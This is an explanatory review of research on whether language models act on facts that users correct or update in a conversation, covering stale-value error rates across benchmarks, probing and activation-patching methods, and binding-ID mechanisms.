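# Whether language models use the facts that users correct or update

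## What it means for a model to use a correction

A user might tell an AI assistant, "Maria's flight leaves on Tuesday. Omar's leaves on Friday. Correction: Maria's leaves on Thursday." A person who hears this will think of Maria as travelling on Thursday. The language model behind the assistant is a program that continues a text by predicting its next word or piece of a word, and it has no step that deletes the first sentence. It draws on the whole conversation for every answer, either by processing the text again or by using numbers it stored the first time. Both "Tuesday" and "Thursday" are still there in sentences about Maria's flight, so they compete as possible answers when somebody asks which day she leaves.

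An entity is the thing a fact is about, such as Maria's flight. An attribute is a property the text gives it, such as leaving on Tuesday. A binding is the link a model keeps between the two, so that it does not assign Maria's departure day to Omar's flight. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who lives in the capital of France, and Bob, who lives in the capital of Thailand. A model that kept only a list of people and a list of cities would lack the information to match Bob to his city.

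An update is a later statement that replaces an earlier one about the same entity. A correction is an update that also says the earlier statement was wrong. "The airline has moved Maria to Thursday" is an update but not a correction. After the latest valid update, Thursday is the current value and Tuesday is an old value. A model that answers "Tuesday" makes an old-value error, which *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls stale binding. Answering "Friday" would be a different mistake, because that is Omar's day.

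### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds the result of its computation to the vector at each token. This running total is called the residual stream, an idea that course notes by the Bau Lab credit to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The numbers that the model computes at a given token and layer are called activations. They change with the text, whereas the weights, the numbers learned in training, stay the same in every conversation.

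Attention heads move information between tokens. As McCormick (2025) explains, each head consists of two independent processes, one that selects positions and one that copies content. For the selection, the head turns the residual stream at the present token into a query vector q, and the residual stream at every visible token j into a key vector kⱼ. The match between query and key gives a score, and the scores become shares of attention:

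sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d  and  aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sₗ)

Here d is the length of the vectors. The head also makes a value vector vⱼ at each token. (This term is unrelated to the current or old value of a fact.) The head mixes the value vectors in proportion to the shares and, after one more multiplication, adds the mixture to the residual stream. If a question about Maria produces a query that fits the keys at "Tuesday" and "Thursday" equally well, the head copies equally from both. If the score for "Thursday" were higher by 2, its share would be about 7.4 times that of "Tuesday".

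A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) points out that the activations at "Tuesday" are therefore identical whether or not a correction follows, so they cannot mark Tuesday as out of date. The activations at "Thursday" can carry information from "Correction" and "Maria's", which come before it. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles by Anthropic's interpretability team, describes how attention scores depend on the residual stream at the query and key positions. In many models, they also depend on the distance between those positions. A preference for Thursday has to come from these factors. It may come from a mark at "Thursday" itself, from the queries at the question's tokens, or merely from Thursday being closer to the question. The model may also store the current day at some token between "Thursday"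 and the question, and read it from there later.

### Conversation, retraining and claims about the world

The correction about Maria changes the model's activations but cannot change its weights, because the binding exists only in the conversation, which began after training ended.

Developers can instead change a fact in the weights, by training on revised text or by editing the weights directly, but this has different problems. For *The Future of Facts* (2026), researchers rewrote every training sentence about an invented fact to give a new answer. The model then generated the new answer and almost never the old one, but when asked to judge statements, it confirmed both answers. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports that updating one fact made some correct answers about connected facts wrong, up to five links away. A chat message cannot cause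 this damage because it doesn't change the model's stored knowledge.

Maria's flight is also a private fact. No training text mentions it, so a model that answers "Tuesday" has most likely taken the day from the conversation. Much research on conflicting information instead studies text that contradicts what the model learned in training. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) includes the question of who wrote *The Double Helix*, with a context that names Vladimir Lenin. To answer correctly, a model has to ignore that context. In tests on such questions with a model from the Qwen family, a system that could fall back on trained knowledge scored 76 to 96 percentage points higher than one that only read the context. A model that always used the latest statement would do well on questions like the one about Maria's flight but badly on questions like the one about the book.

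Knowledge from training can also override a deliberate change. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes a model that researchers had edited to make Swedish the official language of Japan. The model recalled the edit partway through its reasoning but then replaced it with Japanese. This kind of outdated answer comes from training rather than from earlier in the conversation, and a test that mixes the two sources cannot distinguish them. Tests that use private facts avoid this problem because the model did not learn those facts in training. However, they reveal little about how models handle public facts that have changed since training, for which the system in *Don't Pick a Winner* sometimes relied on its outdated memory. Users also make wrong corrections, and any audit has to account for them.

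### Four grades of use

"The model used the correction" can mean at least four things:

- Present: the sentence about Thursday is in the text that the model receives.
- Readable: an outside observer can recover from the activations that Maria now leaves on Thursday.
- Decisive: to the question "When does Maria leave?" the model answers "Thursday", and it does so because of the correction.
- Governing: what follows from the fact follows from the current one. If the user wants a taxi to the airport for Maria, the model books it for Thursday.

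In a three-sentence chat, the correction is easily kept in the model's input. Applications with long histories often give the model a summary or a few retrieved passages instead of the full text, and these may leave the correction out. Retinraj (2026), in *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?*, gave two models procurement, scheduling and allocation tasks whose facts changed four times. With all the current facts in the prompt, the cheaper model, gpt-6-luna, got 99.4% of complete plans right. When it worked from a running summary that it had to keep to about 1,200 characters, it got 61.1% right. The other model, gpt-6.1-sol, got 99.6% right from its summaries, so summarising need not lose an update.

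To test whether a correction is readable from a model's activations, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input and outputs a piece of information such as a day. Dokme and Heck did this in eight models, using 304 cases in which a user looking for a service changed a detail during the dialogue. A probe that had to pick between the two values identified the old one at its original mention in 86.8 to 89.8% of cases and the new one at its own mention in 88.5 to 94.1%, where guessing gives 50%. At the last token before the model acted, however, a probe for which of the two now applied scored only 47.7 to 57.6%. Reading "Thursday" from the activations is therefore a much weaker result than reading "Thursday is Maria's current day". The probe's failure also does not settle whether a model can use the correction, because in a related test, three of the larger models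 chose correctly in 76 to 82% of the cases that the probe got wrong.

A successful probe shows that information is available to a model, but the model may not use it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The network takes three numbers, i, j and k. Its three hidden units compute i + j, i + j + k and k, and the output multiplies them by 0, 1 and 0. A probe can therefore read i + j or k perfectly from units that have no effect on the output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) makes the same point by noting that someone with the right instruments might work out a word from the ripples its letters make in a pond, which is no evidence that the pond represents the word. Researchers can test whether a model uses information by removing it and checking how the predictions change. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) did this and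 found that a property that probes read well may contribute little to the model's task. In Maria's case, a probe might read Thursday from the activations while the model still answers "Tuesday". Guo and colleagues observed this combination in open models.

Failures at the last grade are easy to overlook. The assistant correctly tells the user that Maria leaves on Thursday, and an hour later books her taxi for Tuesday morning. In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He (2026) say that a response depends on an attribute if a different value of that attribute would change the response's substance, whether or not the response mentions the attribute. The taxi booking need not state when the flight leaves, so a checker that extracts the claims in a response and compares them with the conversation may find no claim about the flight.

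*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap. In one example, a user mentions cycling to work and, months later, a broken leg. One type of question asks directly whether the old fact still holds, and another asks for something that depends on it, such as a commute plan. When both remarks concerned the same attribute, Qwen3.5-27B got 76.0% of the direct questions and 39.0% of the dependent ones right. When a change in one attribute invalidated a fact about another, as the broken leg does, the scores were 42.0% and 23.0%. None of these users announces a correction, so the task is harder than Maria's. *Convomem Benchmark* (2025) includes a case much closer to hers, in which a client meeting moves from Tuesday to Friday, and tests unspoken consequences in a separate category.

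The grades are not strictly ordered, because a system can apparently act on a change that it fails to report. Chao and colleagues also tested LiCoMemory, an external memory system, which scored 22.5% on the dependent questions and 15.5% on the direct ones.

The closest published scheme to these grades is Dokme and Heck's "append, select, deploy", in which old and new values accumulate, the model has to work out which applies, and it then has to act on the result. They looked at 687 search conditions that one model, Qwen-7B, had left out of its database queries. In 197 of these, the activations indicated that the condition was active, and the model did not favour a wrong value for it. When the researchers wrote in only the name of the missing field, the model filled in the rest correctly in 93% of these 197 cases, so the information was available to the model but had not reached the query.

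Strong models can often carry an explicit change through to its consequences. Guo and colleagues had four reasoning models book venues and schedule sessions under constraints that changed repeatedly, with the full history in the prompt. The models returned the best action in 88 to 95 of 96 cases, and the remaining answers were malformed, missing or cut off rather than bad decisions. Retinraj also found near-perfect scores, but the prompt held only the current facts, so the models never had to choose between an old fact and a new one. Both sets of tasks had explicit rules, so the results are weaker evidence of how models handle a change that the user mentions in passing.

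### What a correct answer leaves open

"Thursday" is the last day in the message about Maria, so a model that repeated the latest weekday would answer correctly without linking any day to a person. Two more questions show whether a model is using this shortcut. One is about Omar, and the other is about Maria after the user has added, "For the record, Tuesday was only my first guess for Maria."

| Rule that would produce the answer | Maria's day | Omar's day | Maria's day after the added remark |
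|---|---|---|---|
| Latest weekday in the text | Thursday | Thursday (wrong) | Tuesday (wrong) |
| Latest weekday in a sentence about that person | Thursday | Friday | Tuesday (wrong) |
| Latest valid update for that person | Thursday | Friday | Thursday |

Dokme and Heck built this kind of check into their scoring. They wrote pairs of dialogues that contain the same two candidate values and differ only in a final cue that determines which value applies. A model got credit only if it answered both dialogues in a pair correctly, so one with a fixed preference for one of the values would score 50% on single dialogues and zero on pairs. Qwen-7B got 2.7% of the pairs right, and Llama-70B got 72.1%.

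Such variants rule out crude shortcuts, but they do not show where in the model the choice is made. A model might choose Thursday while it processes the correction, or it might keep both days and choose one when the question arrives. Its answers would match the last row of the table either way. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the answer changes. One method is an interchange intervention, which inserts activations from a second, deliberately different prompt.

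Wrong answers call for the same caution, because an answer can match an old fact without being caused by it. In one of Guo and colleagues' booking tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed a plan that broke the current constraints and matched the best plan under earlier ones, even though the prompt for that run contained only the current constraints.

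## How often models answer with the old fact

Models give an old value in anywhere from none to nearly all of their answers, depending on the model and on how often the fact has changed. To count these errors, researchers have to check which wrong value the model gave. They also have to compare prompts that contain updates with equally long prompts that do not, because long prompts cause mistakes too. Guo and colleagues did both in a benchmark called Controlled In-Context Memory (CICM). A program builds its cases from explicit rules, so the researchers know the current value and every old value in advance.

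### One fact that changes many times

In the simplest test, a text gives one variable a value, then a new value, and so on, with unrelated lines in between to set the length. The model has to name the latest value. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was nearly perfect when the variable never changed. With updates, it got 333 of 900 prompts wrong, and in 331 of those it gave an old value of the right variable. The other two answers copied a different value from the text. Longer prompts lowered its accuracy, but additional old values lowered it more:

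| Lines in the prompt | Correct with 2 old values | Correct with 8 old values |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 91% | 51% |
| 40 | 85% | 45% |
| 80 | 70% | 38% |

Larger models stay accurate with more updates. When 320-line prompts contained 64 old values, GPT-4o answered 7 of 50 prompts with an old value and Qwen2.5-72B answered 11 that way, and they made no other mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B gave an old value 16 times and also made other kinds of mistakes. All three answered every 320-line prompt correctly when it contained no updates.

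A harder version consists of 384 exchanges between a user and an assistant about such things as meeting rooms and pickup lockers. One identifier has 256 old values before its current one, and a later message mentions an old identifier while marking it as obsolete. There were 36 of these conversations:

| Model | Current value | Old value | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 32 | 4 |
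| GPT-4o | 4 | 32 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o also got all 36 conversations right in each of two control versions. In one, neutral text replaced the old values. In the other, the same updates applied to a different record. A long conversation full of updates therefore led to errors only when the updates concerned the fact in question.

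The table does not show whether GPT-5 and Gemini did better because they are better models or because they had more room to reason. Qwen and GPT-4o could write one sentence of explanation, whereas GPT-5 and Gemini could use up to 8,192 tokens and DeepSeek up to 32,768. One sentence of reasoning improved Qwen's accuracy on the 80-line prompts, but all its remaining errors were old values.

The closest figures for a fact that changes once come from CICM's dialogues about meals, music and learning styles. Qwen2.5-7B gave the current value in 88 of 120 dialogues in which the preference had changed once and the user did not mention the old one again. In a second set of dialogues, on six subjects and with one or four old values, Llama-3.1-8B answered 697 of 720 prompts correctly and GPT-4o answered all 720 correctly. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, also checked a sample of 50 of these dialogues and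 found the current value every time. A strong model should therefore rarely get Maria's day wrong after one plain correction, but a small model might, especially if the conversation also contains updates about other things.

### Many facts at once

Models did much worse in other experiments. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) borrowed a method from psychology for studying "proactive interference", in which earlier information disrupts the recall of later information. They gave models a stream of updates about 46 subjects, such as visual art, tools and landforms. Each subject received between 3 and 400 values, and the updates to different subjects were mixed at random. The models then had to give the latest value for every subject.

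Each time the number of values per subject doubled, accuracy fell by about the same number of percentage points. The mid-sized models started at 100%, and all but one had dropped to 0% by 400 values. The largest models stayed relatively accurate. A model's size predicted its resistance to interference, but the length of text it could accept did not.

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, ran a similar test on 39 models, but asked for either the latest value of each subject or the first after the same stream of updates. Average accuracy on the latest values fell from 94% with three values per subject to 3% with 300. Accuracy on the first values also started at 94% but fell only to 25%. All 39 models did better overall on the first values. In experiments of this type, people usually show the opposite pattern, with new information displacing old.

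GPT-5's accuracy on the latest values declined in this study, although it made no errors on Guo and colleagues' conversations with 256 old values. The number of facts that a model has to report at once probably explains much of the difference. Wang and Sun tested this by keeping the stream the same length and asking about fewer subjects, which the instructions named beforehand. Llama 4 Maverick scored close to 100% when it had to report the values for two subjects and below 5% when it had to report them for all 46. An assistant that has to write out a full itinerary after many changes faces something closer to the 46-subject task than one that only has to say when Maria leaves.

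Some of the scores in Chattaraj and Raj may also reflect failures that have little to do with old values. They test models with different numbers of values per subject and summarise accuracy as the area under a curve, with a maximum of about 188. OpenAI's o1 scored 186.4 on first values and 22.0 on latest values. If straight lines connect the tested points, a model would score 22.0 by being perfect with three values per subject and getting nothing right with ten or more. It would be odd for a model to find the first of 300 values reliably but never the last of ten, unless something else had gone wrong, such as the format of its answers. Across all the models they tested, 42.5% of the errors on latest values were answers with no value, and 56.1% were old values of the right subject. The result for o1 is therefore weak evidence that reasoning models confuse old facts with new ones.

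Telling a model to disregard the old values helped very little. When Wang and Sun inserted an instruction to forget all previous updates to a subject, accuracy at 100 updates rose by less than 10 percentage points, and wrong answers clustered on the values just before the instruction. They got better results by making the earlier task look finished, using a fake exchange in which the user asked for all the current values, the assistant answered, and the user then announced a new list. With this exchange in place, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it otherwise did at 30 to 45. However, the exchange makes the model discount everything before it, including facts that the user hasn't corrected and still needs the model to know.

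They also compared four models with versions that reason step by step before answering, and only one of the four did better with reasoning. They had finished all their experiments by May 2025. GPT-5's later success with a single fact shows that some reasoning models can handle very long runs of updates, but not that those models could report 46 such facts at once.

### Which old value comes back

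When a fact has changed several times, a wrong answer could be the previous value, the first value, or any value in between. The three studies differ on which is most common.

| Study | Facts the model has to report | Errors after few updates | Errors after many updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 1 | Mostly the most recent old value | Recent old values still overrepresented |
| Wang and Sun | 46 | Values just before the current one | Early values, and values that were never in the text |
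| Chattaraj and Raj | 46 | Early values | Near the middle on average |

The first two studies agree more than they seem to. In Guo and colleagues' test, all 54 of Qwen2.5-7B's old-value errors gave the more recent value when there were two old values. The most recent value accounted for 81% of these errors with four old values and 44% with eight. Random choice among the old values would give 50%, 25% and 12.5%. As updates accumulated, Qwen's errors included more of the earlier values, as Wang and Sun also found at moderate loads, but they still favoured recent ones. The findings differ when there are more updates. In the tests with 64 old values, all seven of GPT-4o's errors gave one of the two most recent old values, and none of the three large models ever returned the first, whereas many errors in Wang and Sun's overloaded models came from the earliest part of the stream.

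Those models had to track 46 subjects, whereas Guo and colleagues' models tracked one. Both results could hold, because a model that gets nearly every answer wrong may well make different errors from one that still gets most answers right.

The early values in Chattaraj and Raj are harder to reconcile, because they appear with only three values per subject, where most models were nearly perfect. On a scale from 0 for the start of the sequence to 1 for the end, the wrong values had an average position of 0.12. With so few values, an average that low means that most of the errors were the very first value. (A separate figure of 14% for the very first value does not fit this, unless it covers other levels too.)

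The layout of their prompts may be one reason. Each sequence began with a block of 46 initial values, one for each subject, before the mixed updates started. This gave the first values a distinctive place, which they did not have in the randomly mixed stream of the 2025 study. A few weak models may also have produced most of the errors. Llama-3.2-1B scored 1.0 out of about 188 on latest values, so it must have got almost all of them wrong even with three values per subject. It answered 74% of questions about the first value correctly. A model that always gives the first value would produce this pattern. Since the 39 models averaged 94% with three values per subject, one such model could account for a large share of the errors.

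At higher levels, the average position of the wrong values moved towards the middle. An average near 0.5 could mean that models chose old values at random, or that they chose a mixture of very early and very late ones. To tell which, researchers would need to compare the full distribution of each model's wrong answers with one subject and with many, on otherwise identical prompts. None of the three studies made that comparison.

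### When somebody mentions the old value again

People often mention a value again after replacing it. A user might say, "I had it down as Tuesday at first," shortly before asking when Maria leaves. In CICM's preference dialogues, when Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B answered with an old value after a mention like this, it was the one just mentioned in 94.5 to 100% of cases.

In half of the 1,200 dialogues, the user remarked near the end that they were "still thinking about" the old value when comparing options. Qwen gave an old value in 84.8% of the dialogues with this remark and in 14.5% of those without it. GPT-4o's rates were 19.0% and 2.3%. The wording exaggerated the effect, because a person could reasonably take the remark to mean the user had changed their mind again. Guo and colleagues therefore replaced it with a statement that the value was an earlier choice and no longer current. Qwen's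 rate fell to 25.5% and GPT-4o's to zero.

Their cleanest test used 600 pairs of dialogues. The dialogues in each pair contained the same messages, but the statement that the old value was obsolete came 20 to 32 messages before the question in one and 2 to 8 messages before it in the other. When the statement came closer to the question, Qwen's old-value answers rose from 14.8% to 36.7%, and its correct answers fell from 58.8% to 46.7%. GPT-4o never gave the old value in either position, and its accuracy barely changed, from 98.3% to 96.5%. For a model like Qwen, then, saying just before the question that Tuesday no longer applies can make the model more likely to answer "Tuesday".

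Trying to clarify the question could also lower accuracy. In the 600 dialogues that had originally contained the ambiguous remark, Qwen got 62.5% right once the old value was clearly labelled as obsolete, but only 39.2% when the question also explained that later mentions of earlier choices were not updates. With the same change, GPT-4o went from 98.5% to 99.3%. Guo and colleagues suggest that the phrase "earlier choices" may have drawn Qwen towards those choices, but they could not confirm this because they also changed other parts of the question.

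The effect of position varies even among small models. In the set covering six subjects, moving the old value closer to the question raised the rate at which Qwen answered with it from 21.7% to 27.8%, but Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from 3.9% to 2.8%. Qwen's increase came entirely from records with several fields. For single values, its answers with the old value fell from 14 to 11. An evaluation that places the old value in only one position could therefore overstate or understate how well a model handles corrections.

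### Updates that depend on one another

Models that handle hundreds of plain updates can still fail when each update depends on the ones before it. Guo and colleagues wrote logs for an imaginary warehouse and an imaginary software-release system, each with 16 slots holding 16 items. An operation on slots 9, 11 and 15 moves the item in slot 9 to slot 11, the one in 11 to 15, and the one in 15 back to 9. Some operations are marked as aborted or as tests and move nothing. After 2,048 operations, the model has to say which item is in a particular slot, working everything out in text without tools.

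GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 such questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. When the prompt listed the final contents of the slots, both got all 40 right. In 9 of its 22 failures, Opus reached the limit of 128,000 tokens before finishing its answer. In the other 13, it named an item that had been in the slot earlier.

Calling those 13 answers old-value errors means less than it does for Maria's flight, because sixteen items circulate through the same slots for hundreds of moves and almost any wrong item will have been in the slot at some point. In one failure that the researchers traced, Opus worked backwards through the log and got the item's 210 most recent moves right, then picked the wrong slot at a single operation. This was a bookkeeping error, not a preference for an outdated statement over a newer one. No line in these logs states the current value, so a model has to compute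 it from the whole chain of moves.

Small follow-up tests suggest that less history, or a reliable summary of it, would help. Sol failed on all four pilot logs, but got all four right when the researchers removed the irrelevant operations. It also got all four right when they kept the full log and inserted a correct list of the slots' contents before the last 512 operations. They also tried 1,024-line logs in which some moves took effect only when a later line confirmed them. Opus got 12 of 17 right, compared with 16 of 17 when the same moves took effect immediately, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance.

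Frequent changes and complicated rules alone did not cause such failures. Four reasoning models made no bad decisions in the booking and scheduling tasks when given the full histories, which contained up to 96 instructions. Projects inherited shared requirements unless they had their own, and users sometimes withdrew an instruction. The researchers chose scenarios in which at least two other plans had been best at an earlier stage, so a model using old requirements could plausibly have chosen a wrong plan.

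The same models did better on the decision tasks than on the logs. DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the best action in 92 of 96 decisions but answered only two of four pilot logs correctly. Claude Sonnet 5 got 88 of 96 decisions right but ran out of tokens on all four logs. In the decision tasks, a model can find each requirement by looking for the latest instruction that still applies. That doesn't work for the logs, because a mistake about one move carries over into every later one. A correction to Maria's day is like the decision tasks, but a plan that several people have rearranged step by step, describing each change relative to the last, may be more like the logs.

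### How scoring can hide the error

A benchmark that reports only accuracy does not show whether a model returned an old fact. *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced ICF-Bench, a set of about 2,000 dialogues that test whether models can disregard information that no longer applies. Models did well when the dialogues had no interfering information, but much worse when it was present. Better memory without interference did not lead to better results with it.

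Guo and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on this benchmark's 783 questions about changing preferences, once with free answers and once as multiple choice. Accuracy was almost the same, at 69.3% and 70.9%, but the model gave an old preference in 82.1% of its wrong free answers, compared with 29.4% of its wrong multiple-choice answers. That is 197 old preferences in the free answers and about 67 in the multiple-choice ones.

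Classifying the 783 free-form answers took some judgement. GPT-4o labelled 577 of them, and a comparison with human labels covered only 40 examples. Even if 20 of GPT-4o's labels were wrong in the least favourable way, old preferences would still make up 73.8% of the errors, so labelling mistakes are unlikely to explain the gap.

Guo and colleagues conclude that multiple choice hides the retrieval of old values without preventing it. The results also fit another explanation, that the listed options introduce answers the model would not have produced on its own and so lead to different mistakes. Either way, a multiple-choice test would misrepresent what Qwen writes when a user asks a question without listing options. To measure how often the model answers "Tuesday", an evaluator has to let it answer freely and then compare the answer with every value given for Maria's flight.

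Models can also fail to keep track of changes without answering with an old value. The same researchers looked for old-value errors in two existing tests, counting only wrong answers that exactly matched an earlier state of the right entity. These made up 25.9% of errors on Entity Tracking, which asks about the changing contents of boxes, and 1.4% on BABILong, a test of reasoning over long texts.

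Users are unlikely to notice these errors from the way a model answers. In Chattaraj and Raj's tests, more than 97% of the wrong answers about first and latest values combined contained no sign of uncertainty.

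## How models link entities to attributes, and how interventions reveal it

Interchange interventions can help show where a model stores the link between Maria and her day. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for the method, including activation patching, causal tracing and resample ablation.

### Copying an activation into another prompt

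Suppose a model reads, "Maria's flight leaves on Tuesday. Omar's leaves on Friday. Maria's flight leaves on", and continues with "Tuesday". A second prompt is identical except that Maria leaves on Monday. An intervention on this pair takes four steps:

1. Run the second prompt and save the activation at "Monday" in one layer, such as layer 20.
2. Run the original prompt and record how strongly the model favours each day as the next word.
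3. Run the original prompt again, but overwrite the activation at "Tuesday" in layer 20 with the saved one. The model computes everything that depends on that activation from the new version.
4. Compare the answers from the two runs of the original prompt.

If the model now answers "Monday", the copied activation was enough to change the answer in this prompt. If it still answers "Tuesday", it probably took the day from somewhere else. For example, the activation at a later token may already contain a copy of "Tuesday" by layer 20.

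Some copies change the answer for uninteresting reasons. In the lowest layer, the activation at "Monday" contains little more than the word, so copying it is like editing the prompt. At the last token in the top layer, the activation already contains the answer. The informative results come from the layers and positions in between, but a single copy reveals little about them. *PatchLens* (2026) explains that researchers normally repeat the experiment over many layers, token positions and pairs of prompts.

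### Measuring a partial change

An intervention may weaken an answer without replacing it. Before choosing the next token, a model gives every token a score called a logit. Researchers often track the gap between two logits, such as the logit for the correct day minus the logit for the wrong one. A gap of 3 means the model assigns the correct day about 20 times the probability of the wrong one, because e³ ≈ 20.

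To turn this into a percentage, they need a run in which the model succeeds and a similar one in which it fails. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) calls these the clean run and the corrupted run. They then repeat the failed run with an activation from the successful one and calculate the recovery R:

R = 100 × (gap after replacement − gap in failed run) / (gap in successful run − gap in failed run)

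Imagine a model that correctly gives Maria's new day, Thursday, in a short conversation but answers "Tuesday" in a long one. The gap between Thursday and Tuesday is +3 in the short conversation and −2 in the long one. After the replacement, the gap in the long conversation is +1.5:

R = 100 × (1.5 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 100 × 3.5 / 5 = 70

The replacement restored 70% of the difference. The model now answers "Thursday", though less confidently than in the short conversation. With these gaps, the answer changes once R passes 40.

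Two activations can each recover 70%, because both carry the same day or because one passes it on to the other, so R does not measure the share of the mechanism that an activation contains. R is also unreliable when the successful and failed runs have almost the same gap, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

Counting only changed answers would miss smaller effects that matter. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a component which consistently halves the logit difference between the two answers is important even if it never changes the answer on its own, because three such components together would.

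Researchers can also copy in the opposite direction, from the failed run into the successful one, to see whether the answer breaks. The two directions can give different results. If two tokens both carry "Thursday" and either is enough for the correct answer, copying one into the failed run may repair the answer, while overwriting only one in the successful run may not change it.

Path patching extends activation patching to the connections between components, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field. It changes only what one component passes to another, and every other component still receives the original activation. Path patching could show, for instance, whether the activation at "Thursday" affects the answer through one particular attention head.

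### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt used interchange interventions to study how a model tracks which attribute belongs to which of two people. They proposed that the model gives an entity and its attribute matching labels, called binding IDs. "Maria" and "Tuesday" would carry the first ID, and "Omar" and "Friday" the second. To answer a question about Maria, the model would retrieve the attribute whose ID matches hers.

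They also proposed that the model attaches a label by simple addition:

activation at "Maria" = content vector for Maria + entity vector for ID 1

activation at "Tuesday" = content vector for Tuesday + attribute vector for ID 1

The entity vector and the attribute vector for an ID can differ, as long as the model treats them as a pair.

Their main experiments used LLaMA-30B and short texts that assigned a country to each of two people. The model had to name the capital city in which one of them lived. The researchers replaced the activations at one country, in all layers, with those from a different text and kept the activations at both names and the other country fixed. The model then gave the new country's capital for the person whose country had been replaced, and its answer for the other person did not change. The activations at a country therefore held both the country and information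 about which person it belonged to.

A model might instead match people to countries by their positions in the text. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt altered the position information that the model attaches to each token, so that the two people swapped places. The answers hardly changed. Moving the countries had a small effect, because the model slightly favoured the later one, regardless of whose it was. Such a bias would tend to help with corrections, which always come after what they replace.

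To test the addition formula, they had to separate the ID from the content. They took the activations at the second country in many texts, subtracted those at the first country in others, and averaged over 500 samples. The countries varied at random, so their content cancelled out and left the difference between the two IDs. They could then swap the IDs without changing the countries by adding this difference at the first country and subtracting it at the second. They did the same for the people.

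| What they changed | Correct for the first person | Correct for the second person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 100% |
| The countries' IDs | 0% | 3% |
| The people's IDs | 0% | 1% |
| Both sets of IDs | 97% | 99% |
| Random vectors of the same size | 97–98% | 100% |

"Correct" here means matching the original text, and the measure compares only the two answers the text makes possible. An accuracy of 0% therefore means the model gave each person the other's country. When the researchers swapped both sets of IDs, the labels matched again and the answers were correct again.

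Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model they tested from the Pythia and LLaMA families, and the interventions worked better in larger models. The binding IDs also seem fairly general. In texts with three people, where guessing would give 33% accuracy, they replaced the IDs with ones measured on other tasks. IDs from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%, and IDs from a task that listed all the people before any of the countries gave 87%. IDs from a task with longer attributes, based on biographies, gave only 47%. They also found one question-answering task for which the model used a different mechanism, which they call direct binding, so a test for binding IDs could fail on a model that links facts in another way.

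Some pairs of IDs are easier for the model to tell apart than others. New IDs made by mixing existing ones also worked, provided that the two people's IDs were far enough apart. When the researchers moved them close together, accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing between the two.

### Labels for order

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that order of mention determines where each label lies. Their prompts placed seven objects in seven boxes, beginning with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the activations at the box names. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the boxes lay along one of these directions in the order they were mentioned.

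They then moved the activation for Box Z along this direction in equal steps and asked the model what the box contained. After one step, the model answered "stone" instead of "coffee", and after two it answered "map". A third step should have produced "coat" but gave "map" again, and a fourth gave "string", the fifth object in the list. Dai and colleagues attribute this irregularity to each place in the order covering a range of values, so that a fixed step can stay within one range or skip the next. On average over many prompts, the object three places later got its largest boost at about three steps. They found similar patterns in Llama3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models.

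Order here means whether an entity is the first or second of its kind, which doesn't depend on how many other words come in between. This is consistent with the experiment in which moving people to new positions changed little, because Feng and Steinhardt changed the token positions but not the labels that the model had already computed.

In a list with one object per box, a label for order and a label for binding identify the same pairs. They identify different pairs after a correction changes Maria's day from Tuesday to Thursday, because Maria is still the first person mentioned but Thursday is the third day mentioned. A model that matched people to days only by order would still answer "Tuesday" for Maria.

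### Pointers and addresses

After matching labels, the model still has to use the match to retrieve the right word. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces this process in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In one of the paper's stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to identify what Carla believes the cup contains.

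The researchers describe a pattern they call a lookback, in which the model copies one label to two places. One copy, the address, is stored with some content, the payload, at a token the model may need later, such as "coffee". The other copy, the pointer, is stored at the token where the model produces its answer. An attention head turns the pointer into a query and the addresses into keys, then copies the payload from the address that matches best.

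The model produces the answer with two lookbacks. In the first, it matches the labels for Carla and the cup to the address at "coffee" and retrieves the label "second drink". In the second, it uses that label as a pointer to fetch the word "coffee". Copying the word directly would be simpler, so the researchers needed evidence that the model has an intermediate pointer.

They got it by copying from a story in which Carla comes first and has tea, while Bob comes second and has water. The question is still about Carla's cup. Copying the activation at the last token gave different results depending on the layer:

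| Layers of the copied activation | Answer to the original story | Likely content |
|---|---|---|
| 34 to 52 | Beer | A pointer to the first drink |
| After 56 | Tea | The answer itself |

"Beer" is not the correct answer for either story, and the second story does not mention beer, so a copied word could not have produced this answer. A pointer to the first drink would produce it, because beer is the first drink in the original story. The researchers had predicted this answer from their account, and it appeared consistently across the 80 cases.

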